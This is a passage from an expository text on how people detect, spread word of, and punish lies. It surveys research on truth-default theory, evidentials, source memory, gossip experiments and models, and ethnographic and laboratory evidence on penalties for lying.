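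In a 1996 diary study that Graham describes, DePaulo and colleagues had 77 students and 70 other adults record their own lies for a week. The students reported that about 23% of their lies were discovered, and the other adults reported about 15%. These rates are close to the one-in-five chance of discovery in the earlier example of when a lie is worth telling, but most of the recorded lies were trivial, and liars may not know about every lie that someone discovers.

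### Trust until something goes wrong

Levine explains these findings with truth-default theory, which holds that people normally presume others are honest and don't consider the possibility of a lie until something triggers suspicion. The trigger might be an obvious motive, strange behaviour, a conflict with what the listener knows or a warning from someone else, and it may come long after the lie.

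In IAI's *When to believe lies*, Levine defends this default by arguing that checking every statement would be an unthinkable burden. The default can also be more accurate. If nine statements in ten are honest, someone who believes everything is right 90% of the time, while someone who judged each statement as well as Bond and DePaulo's participants did would be right only about 60% of the time (0.9 × 61% + 0.1 × 47%).

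This sounds like the view that Sperber and colleagues rejected. They argued that people could not notice a trigger without already being vigilant, and that default trust treats the mind like an old-fashioned computer program, in which each mechanism does nothing until its turn comes. But both theories expect listeners to believe most of what they hear, to become warier when a speaker has a motive to lie or contradicts something they know, and to learn little from a speaker's face.

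Levine and Sperber's group disagree mainly about what happens before a hearer becomes suspicious. Levine thinks the hearer isn't considering deception at all, whereas Sperber and colleagues think some mechanism is already monitoring the speaker and the claim, mostly unconsciously. The unsuspected lies in the Spanish diaries fit either theory, because the students could report only what they were aware of. In Richter's spelling experiment, people reacted to false sentences without being asked to judge them, which suggests that hearers do monitor content. But Levine could accept that result, because people can notice that a sentence is false without considering whether the speaker is honest.

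Another explanation, from Street, is that people who lean towards belief are making a sensible guess. If Lara has seen a photograph of Mark beside the Eiffel Tower, she will use it to judge his claim that he has never been to France. Without such evidence, she will rely on the fact that people, and Mark in particular, are usually honest. Sánchez and colleagues report that Street's team tested this in 2016 and found that participants relied more on general information as the clues about a particular statement became less informative.

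### Languages that mark the source

Proof of a lie usually comes from elsewhere, so it helps to know where a speaker got a claim. English speakers can leave out the source. "José has played football" is correct whether the speaker watched the match or heard about it from a cousin.

Speakers of Tariana, a language of the Brazilian Amazon, have to indicate how they know what they are saying. In *Evidentiality* (2004), the linguist Alexandra Aikhenvald explains that they do this with verb endings. To say that José played, a speaker uses one ending if she saw him play and another if she only heard the game. Other endings show that she inferred it from visible traces, assumed it from what she knows of his habits, or heard it from someone else. Linguists call such markers evidentials. Aikhenvald estimates that about a quarter of the world's languages have them, though many distinguish only two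 or three kinds of source.

Evidentials, the grammatical markers of how a speaker knows something, don't prevent lying. Aikhenvald notes that a speaker can give true information with a false source, for example by using the "seen" ending for something she only heard about. But that ending commits her to having seen the event, so hearers can also check whether she was there.

Anna Papafragou and colleagues found in 2007 that young children learning Korean were no better than children learning English at reasoning about where information came from, even though Korean has evidentials, which mark a speaker's source. They were testing whether having to mark sources makes people better at keeping track of them.

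### Forgetting who said it

A hearer may know the source of a claim at the time and forget it later. The psychologist Marcia Johnson and colleagues argued in an influential 1993 review that memories do not usually come with a record of their source, so people infer it from what the memory is like. For instance, people may conclude that they witnessed an event because they remember vivid sights and sounds, or that they thought of something themselves because they remember the mental effort. These inferences are usually right, but they go wrong in predictable ways.

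People often mistake familiarity for knowledge. In a 1989 experiment by Larry Jacoby and colleagues, people read a list of names, such as Sebastian Weisdorf, knowing that none were famous. When tested immediately afterwards, they easily rejected these names. A day later, the names still felt familiar but people had forgotten why, and they called them famous more often than they did unknown names they had not read.

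People also confuse similar sources. In a 1978 study by Shelley Taylor and colleagues, people who had watched a group discussion often attributed a remark to the wrong speaker, and they confused speakers of the same sex more often than speakers of different sexes. Someone who makes this mistake may blame an honest person for a false claim.

Liars benefit most when people remember a claim but forget the reason for doubting it. In 1951 Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles attributed to either a trustworthy source or an untrustworthy one, such as the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The trustworthy sources changed more minds at first, but the difference had disappeared four weeks later. Many of the students could still name the source when asked, so they had stopped connecting it with the claim rather than forgotten it. Later researchers found that this "sleeper effect" depends on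 the conditions and is stronger when people learn the source only after reading the message.

Asking people where they learned something can help them avoid confusing one source with another. Lindsay and Johnson (1989) showed people a picture and then a misleading description of it. People who were asked only whether an object had been in the picture often said yes to objects mentioned only in the description. This error largely disappeared when people were asked instead where they had come across each object.

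### Do people remember cheats?

If evolution has shaped human memory to protect people from exploitation, people might remember cheats especially well. In a study published by Linda Mealey and colleagues in 1996, students looked at photographs of men alongside invented descriptions, some of which presented the man as a cheat. A week later, the students recognized the faces of the men described as cheats better than the others.

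Other researchers had trouble repeating this. Pat Barclay and Martin Lalumière found in 2006 that people remembered cheats no better than cooperative people, and Bettina Mehl and Axel Buchner found the same in 2008. Barclay then varied how common cheats were and found that people remembered whichever type was rarer, so they remembered cooperative people better when most people were cheats.

A 2009 study by Buchner and colleagues helps explain the conflicting results. Participants were no better at recognizing the faces of cheats, but when they did recognize one, they were better at remembering that he had cheated. A hearer needs to remember the cheating, because recognizing the face alone could make the cheat seem like an old acquaintance. In further experiments by the same group, people remembered behaviour better when it clashed with someone's appearance, which suggests that surprise plays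 a part. So the evidence does not favour a special memory for cheats' faces. These studies mostly concern cheating in business or games, and memory for people who say false things may work differently.

### Chains and independent witnesses

Even with a perfect memory, a hearer knows only the last person in a chain of tellers. Suppose a report passes through five people, each of whom repeats it faithfully nine times in ten, whatever the others do. The chance that all five do so is

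0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

So the chain passes a claim on accurately only about 59% of the time, even though each person in it is fairly reliable. With seven people, the figure falls below half.

The final version can still be right if one mistake undoes another. If the report is a yes or no, and every mistake reverses it, the fifth person passes on the original answer about 66% of the time. Most stories can go wrong in many more ways, so mistakes rarely cancel out.

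People can check a claim by going back to someone nearer the event, but that is not always possible. Early Muslim scholars faced this problem with hadiths, which are reports of what Muhammad said and did. They recorded who had passed on each report, and compiled biographies of these people to judge whether each was reliable and could have met the next person in the chain.

A second witness can make up for much of this uncertainty, but only if she has her own access to the facts. In the earlier example, an honest mechanic's word multiplied the buyer's odds that a car was reliable by 9, from 3:7 to 27:7, a probability of about 79%. If a second, equally good mechanic inspects the car herself and agrees, she multiplies the odds by 9 again, to 243:7, a probability of about 97%.

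If she only repeats what the first mechanic told her, she would agree whether the car was reliable or not, so her agreement adds nothing. The factor stays at 9 and the probability at 79%. Even occasional copying makes her agreement much weaker evidence. If she copies half the time and inspects the car the other half, and the buyer can't tell which, her chance of agreeing is 95% if the car is reliable and 55% if it isn't. The combined factor is then only about 15.5 and the probability about 87%.

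People are not good at making this adjustment. Kimberlee Weaver and colleagues found in 2007 that when one group member repeated an opinion several times, people thought more of the group shared it. Sami Yousif, Rosie Aboody and Frank Keil (2019) gave people several articles that agreed with one another. Readers were just as confident in the conclusion when all the articles relied on one original source as when each had its own, even if they had just said that agreement between independent sources was more believable.

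## How does gossip turn one person's discovery into a reputation?

When a "reliable" used car breaks down after a week, the buyer learns something about the dealer that nobody else knows yet. The earlier example of when a lie pays assumed that when the victim warned four others, they all broke with the liar, costing him 20 each. Suppose instead that each of them does so with probability *q*. His expected loss on discovery is then 20 + 80*q*, including the 20 he loses from the victim. Since one lie in five comes to light, a lie that gains him 10 stops paying when

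0.2 × (20 + 80*q*) > 10, which means *q* > 0.375

So gossip can deter him even if it fails with more than half of the people it reaches.

Samu and Takács (2021), in *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation*, point out that the gossip has to reflect what the person really did, and each hearer has to believe it and then treat that person differently. If the gossip is about a car dealer who cheated a customer, a hearer might refuse the dealer a favour he would have done for an honest man. Theorists call this indirect reciprocity, because the person who punishes the dealer isn't the one he cheated. Or the hearer might buy his next car elsewhere, which they call partner choice.

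### What people gossip about

Most gossip is less dramatic than the word suggests. Dores Cruz, Thielmann and colleagues (2021), in *Gossip and reputation in everyday life*, sent 309 Dutch people four text messages a day for ten days. Each message asked whether they had recently told or heard something about an absent person, without using the word "gossip". The participants reported 5,284 cases. About three quarters were based on first-hand experience, and about three quarters involved only two people. Negative reports (36%) were only slightly more common than positive ones (33%), and the rest were neutral.

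About 61% of the reports had some bearing on whether the absent person was trustworthy or honest. Honesty was no more prominent than the other qualities, since 61% of reports had a bearing on warmth, 61% on dominance and 59% on competence. The researchers also measured trustworthiness and honesty on a single scale, so a friend who forgets to return a ladder could get the same rating as one who lies about it. Only 15% of the reports concerned someone breaking a social rule. If participants regarded lying as breaking a rule, gossip about lies must have made up less than 15% of the reports.

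The content of reputations also varies from place to place. *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation* (Giardini, Balliet and colleagues, 2021) describes Garfield and colleagues' analysis of ethnographic texts from 153 cultures, which found substantial differences. The Tsimane of Bolivia, for example, rate male leaders as more trustworthy and physically dominant than other men, but not consistently as more generous or knowledgeable. Among the Chabu of Ethiopia, learning and intelligence best predict which men lead.

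Lying is nonetheless a familiar charge. *The Truth and Other Irrelevant Aspects of Nukulaelae Gossip* (Besnier, 1994) describes a Pacific atoll with about 350 inhabitants, who believe that bad traits such as lying, avarice and gossiping run in families. They call such a trait a *pona*, and everyone knows which family has which one. Someone from a family of supposed liars has to work very hard to prove that he is different, and people shake their heads knowingly at his slightest slip. He therefore has a reputation for lying before he has any track record. Islanders also dismiss gossip as "words blown around by the wind", although everyone on the atoll regularly takes part in it.

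### Does gossip serve the group or the gossiper?

Anthropologists have long disagreed about what gossip is for. In *Gossip and Scandal*, Gluckman (1963) argued that it holds groups together. When people criticize others for failing to live up to the group's values, they restate those values. Gossip also lets them restrain ambitious members and compare possible leaders without telling anyone directly that he is unsuitable.

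His main example was the Makah, a Native American people in Washington State, whom Elizabeth Colson studied in 1942, when there were about 400 of them. The Makah had once been divided into chiefs, commoners and slaves. By the time Colson arrived, nearly everyone claimed to come from a high-class family and warned her that other families were low-class. If a man said he was descended from chiefs, someone would mention a slave among his ancestors. If he gave generous feasts, his rivals called him newly rich and said he was covering up his low birth. If he stopped, they called him stingy.

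This talk had practical effects. A Makah shopkeeper had to give his relatives credit, which they felt little need to repay. Other Makah preferred to shop with white traders rather than help him grow rich and rise in status. Scandal drove tribal council officers out of public life, along with people who had tried to organize an annual Makah festival. Gluckman concluded that gossip kept the Makah equal. It also kept them distinct from other Americans, because only someone who knew the family histories could join in.

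The anthropologist Robert Paine objected in 1967 that most gossip is "information management". Cox, in *What is Hopi Gossip About?*, takes this to mean that people circulate or withhold information about others to suit their own interests, though he notes that Paine never defined the term. A study of college students by McAndrew, Bell and Garcia, *Who Do We Tell and Whom Do We Tell On?*, gives Paine's view some support. The students ranked 12 pieces of gossip by how interesting they found each one and how likely they would be to repeat it. They were especially keen to pass on damaging news about rivals and good news about friends and lovers.

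The Makah fit both accounts. Each speaker tried to raise his own family above the rest, and because everyone did this, no family rose. But neither account requires the gossip to be true. Colson found that she couldn't place anyone in a class, because the Makah had no agreed standard of who belonged where. They accused each other often but agreed on hardly anyone's reputation. Such gossip can hold down ambitious people, since even a false accusation can do that, but it isn't enough to discourage lying, because for that it must harm liars more than honest people.

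### Do people act on what they hear?

The Dutch participants believed nearly all the gossip they heard, rating it 6.4 on average on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true) and calling 63% of it definitely true. They also seemed ready to act on it. In a separate analysis of 335 reports about the trustworthiness of people the participants saw often, Dores Cruz and colleagues found that the more trustworthy the gossip made someone appear, the more willing the participant was to help that person and the less inclined to avoid them. How trustworthy the person appeared had no clear effect on whether participants intended to confront them, so someone with a bad reputation may notice only that people avoid them.

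The researchers had asked about these relationships before the ten days began, so they could see that opinions had shifted. But they recorded people's intentions rather than their actions, and they couldn't rule out other causes. Experiments can deal with both problems, usually by having strangers play games for money.

In a 2007 experiment by Ralf Sommerfeld and colleagues, players had to decide whether to help someone who couldn't repay them directly. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) summarizes the experiment as showing that gossip could replace direct observation, because players acted on other people's reports even when these were unreliable. Feinberg, Willer and Schultz found in 2014 that gossip promoted cooperation in groups that could also exclude members. Giardini and colleagues point out that players in both experiments had no incentive to lie about one another.

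Being watched may matter as much as being talked about. In 2019 Fehr and Sutter studied a game in which one player decides whether to trust another. Both trust and trustworthiness increased when an observer could send a message about how the trusted player had behaved. But a substantial part of the increase came from the observer's presence, whatever the message contained.

*Gossip Versus Punishment* (Wu, Balliet and Van Lange, 2016) compared gossip with fines by recruiting 265 people online to play four rounds of a public goods game. In this game, each player decides how many points to put into a common pot, which the experimenter enlarges and divides equally. The group earns most if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by keeping their points and sharing in what the others put in. Some players could send notes about a group member to that person's future partners without losing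 points. Some could fine group members, losing one point for every three they took away. Others could do both or neither.

Players contributed an average of 7.4 points a round when gossip was possible and 6.4 when it wasn't, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Punishment had no clear overall effect on contributions, although it may have begun to work in the last two rounds. The effects on earnings were clearer. The averages and differences that Wu and colleagues report imply these total earnings per player:

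| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| **Without gossip** | 63.3 | 48.5 |
| **With gossip** | 66.7 | 61.8 |

Averaged over both columns, gossip raised earnings by about 8 points, while punishment lowered them by about 10. Gossip helped mainly by limiting the damage from punishment (right-hand column), partly because players who could gossip spent less on fines. Where nobody could punish, gossip added only about 3 points, which could easily be chance.

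The benefit also lasted after the gossip ended. In a later game without gossip or fines, players could entrust points to a partner, who chose how many to return. Those who had earlier been able to gossip entrusted 7.9 points, compared with 6.4 for those who had not, and returned 40% of what they received, compared with 32%. However, the experiment favored gossip by making it free and without risk of revenge. Four rounds may also be too few for the benefits of punishment to appear, and Wu and colleagues cite evidence that punishment becomes more efficient when people deal with one another for longer.

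Nearly all of these games measure cooperation, not truth-telling. A player who keeps his points has been selfish, but he hasn't lied. People who fear a reputation for selfishness probably also fear one for lying, but the games don't test this. They also make bad behaviour unusually easy to discover. The computer shows what a player did as soon as the round ends, whereas the American students Park questioned often took weeks or months to find out that someone had lied to them.

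*Learned Insignificance of Credibility Signs* describes a simulation in which three agents talk only about how honest they and the others are. An agent that lies has a 10% chance of giving itself away each time. Each agent tries to appear honest, but it also has to estimate how honest the others are to decide which of their statements to believe. This is the circularity that Morin saw in explaining honest speech by reputation.

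### When does a gossiper gain by lying?

People who gossip usually have some interest in the person they are talking to, in the person they are talking about, or in both. Wu, Számadó and colleagues (2021), in *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies*, built a mathematical model from this. A gossiper's stake in someone is positive if he benefits when that person does well, negative if he benefits when that person does badly, and zero if it makes no difference to him. In their model, telling the truth is in his interest when

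(stake in the hearer × what the hearer gains from the truth) + (stake in the target × what the target gains from the truth) > 0

The target is the person under discussion, and the gains are measured against what would happen if the gossiper lied.

Suppose a woman asks her neighbour whether to hire a builder. If the builder is good, she and the builder each gain 10 if she hears the truth. If he is bad, she still gains 10 from the truth, because she avoids a leaking roof, but he loses 10 in work. The neighbour cares about her a little, so his stake in her is 0.1. His stake in the builder is 0.5 if they are brothers and −0.3 if they are competitors.

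| The neighbour is | The builder is | Value of the truth to the neighbour | The neighbour calls him |
|---|---|---|---|
| His brother | Good | 1 + 5 = 6 | Good |
| His brother | Bad | 1 − 5 = −4 | Good |
| His competitor | Good | 1 − 3 = −2 | Bad |
| His competitor | Bad | 1 + 3 = 4 | Bad |

A brother with these stakes always praises the builder and a competitor always criticises him, so the woman learns nothing from either, just as a buyer learns nothing from the dealer who calls every car reliable. She would learn much more from a brother who warned her against the builder or a competitor who recommended him. If the neighbour had no stake in the builder, even his slight concern for her would make him honest.

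In the model, hearers believe everything and nobody punishes a gossiper for lying. If hearers discounted gossip from interested parties, gossipers would gain less by lying. The Dutch participants were only a little less inclined to believe gossip when the speaker's interests conflicted with the target's or with their own.

Gossipers can also protect themselves by attributing a claim to someone else. Giardini, Vilone and colleagues studied this with 160 students in Valencia in *Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game* (2021). The students played ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of four, then had five minutes to send messages about one another. Each message had to begin with "I know that" or "Someone told me that" and then say that a named player did or didn't cooperate. The students then repeated both stages in new groups.

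Of the messages that began "I know that", 62% were truthful and 22% reversed what the sender had experienced. The other 16% were about people the sender had never played with. Of those that began "Someone told me that", 56% were truthful and 39% reversed what the sender had last heard. The rest were about people the sender had heard nothing about.

These figures are worse than those in the earlier example of a chain of tellers, where each person repeated a report faithfully nine times in ten. Among students who had heard something, only about 59% passed it on unchanged. A single retelling therefore changed reports about as often as five did in that example, although some students may have been correcting a report they knew to be wrong.

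Who lied depended partly on whether groups were competing for pay. Before a final game, two randomly chosen leaders picked their groups, and in half of the sessions only the group that contributed more would get paid for that game. In those sessions, the students who had contributed most to the common pot also sent the largest share of truthful messages. Giardini and colleagues suggest that generous players want accurate gossip because it helps others recognize their generosity, while selfish players benefit if nobody can tell who is generous. When both groups got paid, generous players were hardly more honest than the rest.

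### Cross-checking and friendship

If gossipers with something to gain distort the truth, a hearer might ask someone else or rely on a friend. Samu and Takács tested both solutions on 234 students in Budapest, who repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with a partner or exploit them. After the fifth round, the students could also send each other a happy, neutral or sad face about another player, and rate their trust in everyone from 0 to 100. To create a motive for lying, the experimenters gave each student five rivals and paid more to those whose average rating was higher than their rivals'.

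Hearsay affected students' ratings of each other nearly as much as experience did. A partner's cooperation raised a student's rating of him by about 9 points, and a happy face from someone else raised it by about 7 compared with a neutral one. Students were also vigilant towards the source, giving little weight to a sad face from someone they distrusted. As expected, they sent more negative messages about their rivals than about other players.

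In some sessions, students could ask for a second opinion about the same person. This removed the bias against rivals when little money depended on the ratings, but not when more did. The second opinion often contradicted the first, and students became more reluctant to praise even people they trusted. They cooperated 31% of the time in these sessions, compared with 42% in sessions without either remedy.

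To imitate friendship, the experimenters let students in other sessions answer a message with one of their own. Happy faces then had more influence, but cooperation was no higher, at 40%. This was a very weak imitation, because real friends have a long history and something to lose. Participants in the Dutch study mostly gossiped with people they were close to. On a scale of 0 to 100, they valued their relationship with the hearer at 71 and with the person they were discussing at 48. The hearer has some protection because a friend has an interest in her welfare. The absent person has less protection and isn't there to answer.

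Across all the sessions, cooperation rose from 39% before gossip was possible to 52% when it was introduced, then fell to 30% by the last round. But under every set of rules, students who had cooperated more received more cooperation from others. Samu and Takács conclude that reliable reputations aren't enough to keep people cooperating. Biased gossip still helped students tell good partners from bad ones, though, which is more encouraging for a hearer deciding whom to believe.

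The Dutch study raises a different doubt about cross-checking, because people were no more likely to believe gossip they had heard from several sources than gossip from only one. They may neglect the value of independent witnesses, as readers of agreeing articles did in the experiment by Yousif, Aboody and Keil. But they already believed most gossip so firmly that a second source could not have increased their belief much.

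### How much false gossip is too much?

False gossip weakens the deterrent even if every discovered liar still suffers for it. In the example with four warnings, a liar had a one-in-five chance of losing 100, an expected loss of 20. Suppose that honest speakers have a one-in-ten chance of losing 100 because of a false rumour. Their expected loss is 10, so a liar expects to lose only 10 more than an honest speaker, which is exactly what the liar gains by lying. If false rumours were any more common, speakers would be better off lying than telling the truth.

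Computer simulations have given conflicting results on how much false gossip a reputation system can tolerate. In a 2016 model by Francesca Giardini and Daniele Vilone, cooperation could evolve among agents who chose their partners, even when half of them were cheats and their messages were unreliable. In another model from the same year, by Számadó, Szalai and Scheuring, dishonest gossip made cooperation collapse, even if it was rare at the start.

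Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models represent false gossip. In many models, it is random error at a rate the modeller sets, and reputations can withstand a moderate amount of it. But if agents lie to gain something, and others copy whatever strategy succeeds, lying spreads. Whether liars benefit therefore matters more than how much gossip is false at a given moment.

Experiments with people give a milder picture. Kim Peters and Miguel Fonseca found in 2020 that gossipers lied twice as often when they were competing with one another, but that this had no discernible effect on how much people trusted each other. Gossipers sometimes exaggerated a player's contribution so that others would reward him. In *Scarce and directly beneficial reputations support cooperation* (Samu, Számadó and Takács, 2020), gossip mostly matched what players had done. Players became harsher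 about well-regarded people only when good ratings were both scarce and worth money. However, each experiment lasted only a single session, which gave profitable lies little time to catch on.

Communities can also punish the gossiper. Gluckman stressed that scandal has rules, mainly that people should make open accusations only behind someone's back, and that breaking the rules harms the accuser more than the accused. Colson saw a Makah woman shout insults in the street at another, who walked on singing "The bear went over the mountain", and both women knew that the singer had won. But the rule concerns manners more than accuracy, so a gossiper who lies discreetly may never break it.

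Researchers have recently modeled how quickly reputations should recover. Glaubitz and Fu (2024), in *The Other Side of the Coin*, studied a game in which people decide whether to help one another, and each encounter can affect the reputations of both the helper and the person seeking help. Forgiving rules led to more cooperation than unforgiving ones, but made it easier for selfish players to take over. A community faces a similar choice about accusations of lying. Forgiving quickly reduces the lasting harm to people who are falsely accused, but also to those who did lie.

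People who shun a liar can also damage their own reputations, because anyone who doesn't know the reason sees only a refusal to help. The experiment in *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity* suggests that people make allowances for this. Helping someone raised a player's reputation by one level and refusing usually lowered it by one, but refusing a person with a bad reputation left it unchanged. In the 2020 experiment by Samu and colleagues, well-regarded players who refused a badly regarded partner kept a good reputation but lost a little of it. People who act on gossip may therefore lose a little standing, especially if others haven't heard the same gossip.

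Researchers have begun to run such games with language models as players. Zhu and colleagues (2026) had self-interested models repeatedly decide whether to help one another, and had them write gossip in their own words. *The Reciprocity Gradient* summarizes the result as showing that gossip can sustain cooperation if each model reads the others' messages before it acts. This result also concerns cooperation, and doesn't show whether models would gossip honestly if they gained by lying.

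### What gossip needs

A warning is useful only if the hearer can recognize the person it is about. People on Nukulaelae almost always can. Experimenters have to make players recognizable, and in Budapest they named them after moons, each name beginning with a different letter, so that the others could remember who was who. A dealer who closes his business and opens another under a new name can escape his reputation, because people may not connect the new business with him.

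People also need experiences they can compare. If the dealer told two buyers that their cars were sound, and both cars broke down within a month, each breakdown is separate evidence against him, like the two mechanics' own inspections. The second breakdown makes bad luck a less likely explanation. The buyers can reach this conclusion only because they agree on what a sound car is and because he told them much the same thing. The Makah had no such agreement about rank, so pooling their opinions settled nothing. And if the dealer tells every customer something different in private, each may know of only one odd case.

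Finally, some of the hearers have to be people who might deal with him in the future. In the experiment by Wu, Balliet and Van Lange, the notes went to a player's future partners. The students in Valencia who had most to gain from joining a generous group contributed more than the others in the last rounds before the leaders chose, when their reputations were about to matter. A dealer beside a motorway who sells to passing drivers has much less to fear from gossip, because most of his past customers will never buy from him again and his next customers have never met them.

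## What happens to people who are caught lying?

The mildest penalty for a lie is disbelief. A driver whose dealer lied to him about a car can ignore whatever the dealer says next, which takes no effort and protects him from another lie. People can also punish liars more harshly by mocking, scolding, avoiding, expelling or attacking them. Anthropologists have recorded all of these penalties, but mostly for other offences. The best evidence on how people punish lying comes from laboratory games played for small sums of money.

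### Penalties in a small community

Wiessner (2005), in *Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen*, analysed 308 conversations she had noted down in Botswana and Namibia in 1974 and 1996–97. The Ju/'hoansi lived mainly by hunting and gathering in the 1970s and had settled in permanent villages by the 1990s, but in both periods they lived in groups of 20 to 40 people who shared food widely. Wiessner recorded who criticised whom, for what, and what happened over the following days, weeks or months. She found criticism in 171 of the conversations and praise in only 22.

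Of the 171 cases, 41% were plain complaints, 35% were harsh criticism, and 22% were mockery, jokes or pantomime. In the other 2%, critics also used violence. Unlike the Makah, who accused people openly only in their absence, the Ju/'hoansi usually made sure the offender heard. The offender was present or within earshot in 69% of cases, and in another 21% close relatives were there to pass the criticism on.

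People who had complained harshly about someone were unlikely to share food with the offender until they calmed down. When two men kept acting like big shots, people first joked about them, then criticized them harshly when the men carried on. People refused to share meat with one of them, and he left for a few weeks. The other slaughtered one of his few cows and gave the meat away.

| What followed the criticism | Cases |
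|---|---|
| The target heard it and showed no response | 66 |
| The critics rallied the group against the target | 44 |
| The target put things right or considered it | 22 |
| Others told the critic to stop | 12 |
| The target answered back | 8 |
| Someone left for days, weeks or months | 7 |
| People refused to share or interact | 5 |
| A fight broke out | 5 |
| Ostracism | 2 |

Wiessner estimates that only a third of the complaints that met with silence changed anyone's behaviour. Groups had more effect than individuals. When one person complained, 63% of targets showed no response, compared with 30% when several people joined in.

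Ostracism was rare and usually temporary. One of the best hunters in the area, whom people believed guilty of incest, went into exile in the nearby hills with his family. His relatives kept visiting, and by 1996 he was a respected member of the community. In the 1990s, people in one village drove out a family by jointly refusing to share with them, and asked Wiessner not to give the family anything either. The villagers were angry mainly about the wife's drinking and affairs, and they welcomed her husband and children back after she died.

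A small group has good reason to be lenient, because when it exiles someone it loses the food, childcare and ties to other camps that person provided. Some people therefore held back even when they thought the criticism was fair. Everyone present joined in only 43 of the 128 cases of group criticism, so most offenders kept enough supporters to stay.

Wiessner did not include lying among her nine categories of offence. The closest offences were hiding food, which she counted as stinginess, and malicious gossip, which she counted as trouble-making. The clearest penalties for saying something false came when jealous people wrongly accused others of greed or showing off. The Ju/'hoansi attributed 15 accusations to jealousy, and in every case they eventually told the accuser to be quiet. The penalty was mild but reliable, and it gave people some protection against false rumours. It probably helped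 that accusers spoke in front of neighbours who knew the facts.

The category could be missing even if liars were punished. People who live so close together may have few chances to lie about food or work, and when someone does lie, the others may complain about what the lie was hiding. For months, people criticised one ageing village leader for secretly consuming tea and sugar. They objected both to his taking more than his share and to his hiding it, and an anthropologist could reasonably classify that as a complaint about greed.

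The anthropologist Christopher Boehm surveyed accounts of many small egalitarian societies and described a similar escalation from criticism and ridicule to desertion, expulsion and sometimes killing. He was mainly interested in how groups restrain people who try to dominate them, so his work is better evidence about how groups treat bullies than about how they treat liars.

### Other societies, other penalties

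Larger comparisons have the same gap. For *Norm violations and punishments across human societies*, Garfield, Ringen and colleagues (2023) searched ethnographies of 131 mostly non-industrial societies, one document for each, for punishments of adultery, rape, cowardice in war and breaches of religious or food rules. They found physical punishment in 38% of the documents, material punishment such as fines in 35%, execution in 34% and damage to reputation in 25%. Lying was not a separate category. Adultery often involves deceiving someone, but the figures don't separate punishment for the deception from punishment for the affair.

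The percentages also don't mean that people beat offenders more often than they shame them. Garfield and colleagues point out that people damage reputations in private conversations, which ethnographers often miss. Longer documents contained more evidence of every kind of punishment, so some punishments probably went unrecorded.

The researchers found damage to reputation more often in egalitarian societies and in those that didn't store food, whereas material punishment was more common where people did store food. They had expected reputational damage to be more common in large, stratified societies, where they thought a bad name would do more harm. A possible reason for the pattern is that people who depend on daily sharing can hurt an offender by choosing other partners, while people who store food have something to hand over as a fine.

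People also disagree about which penalties are appropriate. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2021), in *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, asked 22,863 people, many of them students, to rate responses to ten kinds of behaviour, such as listening to music on headphones at a funeral. In every country, the worse people thought the behaviour was, the more they approved of confronting the offender, avoiding him or gossiping about him. But in countries where people disapproved more of physical confrontation and avoidance, they approved more of gossip. None of the scenarios the researchers describe was about lying. If the pattern extends to lies, whether people confront a liar or gossip about him might depend on the country.

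Many offenders go unpunished. In *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, Désilets, Brisson and colleagues (2026) gave 314 people in Quebec, nearly all of them women, short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as swearing in a daycare. On average, participants said they would do nothing in 73% of cases, gossip in 12%, make a derogatory remark in 10% and avoid the person in 5%. After seeing how others had responded to different incidents, they became more likely to choose the punishment they had seen most often. So people seem to learn how to punish from those around them, and a newcomer may not know how others will respond if he lies.

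In 2020, the psychologist Catherine Molho and colleagues asked participants what they had done about offences they had recently come across in daily life. People were more likely to confront an offender if they were the victim, had more power or valued the relationship. Those with less power were more likely to gossip. On this evidence, an employee who catches her manager lying will probably tell her colleagues rather than confront him.

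### What people will pay to punish a lie

Liars usually take something from their victims, so it is hard to tell whether people are punishing the lie or the loss. Economists have tried to separate the two by comparing how people punish a liar with how they punish an honest player who causes the same loss.

*Truth or Consequences* (Brandts and Charness, 2003) reports an experiment with 212 people in Berkeley. A sender first announced whether he would make a generous or a selfish move, and then he and a receiver moved at the same time. The receiver could refuse to play along, which left each of them with 2 units worth $1.50 apiece, but almost nobody did. If she played along, the generous move gave the sender 6 units and the receiver 9, while the selfish move gave him 12 and her 3. After a selfish move, she could give up one of her 3 units to cut his 12 to 2. A sender lied if he promised the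 generous move and made the selfish one. Some senders announced the selfish move and made it, which left the receiver with the same 3 units and the same choice.

Another design compares a lie that the receiver believes with a truth that she doesn't. In *Enjoy the Silence* (Sánchez-Pagés and Vorsatz, 2009), the sender knows which of two actions would give the receiver 5 and himself 1, and which would do the reverse. He can tell her the truth, lie or pay a small fee to stay silent. She gets 1 if she trusts a lie or distrusts a true message. In some sessions, she can then reduce both payoffs to zero, which costs her 1 and the sender 5.

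In *Dishonesty invites costly third-party punishment*, Ohtsubo, Masuda and colleagues (2010) had bystanders, who had no loss of their own to avenge, watch a game in which one player entrusts money to another, who decides how much to return. In the second of two experiments, the dishonest player promised to return more than half of the total and then returned exactly half. Bystanders could pay to reduce the dishonest player's earnings. Because the split was fair, the broken promise was the only thing to punish.

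| Experiment | Punished the liar | Punished an honest player after the same outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Brandts and Charness, receivers who decided in advance | 28% | 12% |
| Brandts and Charness, receivers who decided after seeing the move | 56% | 27% |
| Sánchez-Pagés and Vorsatz | Over 42% | 4% or 18%, depending on the fee for silence |
| Ohtsubo and colleagues, bystanders | 53% (16 of 30) | 3% (1 of 30) |

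People in all three experiments punished the lie as well as the outcome. But many victims did not punish the sender, even though it would have cost them little money and they knew for certain that the sender had lied. The Berkeley receivers were about twice as likely to punish when they were reacting to something that had already happened, which suggests that anger plays a part, but that figure is based on only 16 lies.

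In the Berkeley experiment, lying was profitable when receivers decided in advance, but not when they reacted to the sender's actual move. When they decided in advance, a liar whose partner played along earned about 9.2 units on average, compared with 6.3 for a sender who promised the generous move and made it. When they reacted to the actual move, liars averaged about 6.4 units and senders who kept the generous promise about 6.5, including small rewards from grateful receivers. Punishment cost the average liar 5.6 units, which wiped out the gain from lying, but only because receivers discovered every lie. If they had discovered one lie in five, as in the earlier example of when a lie pays, punishment would have cost the average liar only about 1.1 units, far less than the 6 he gained. Senders who openly announced the selfish move did best, with about 9 units.

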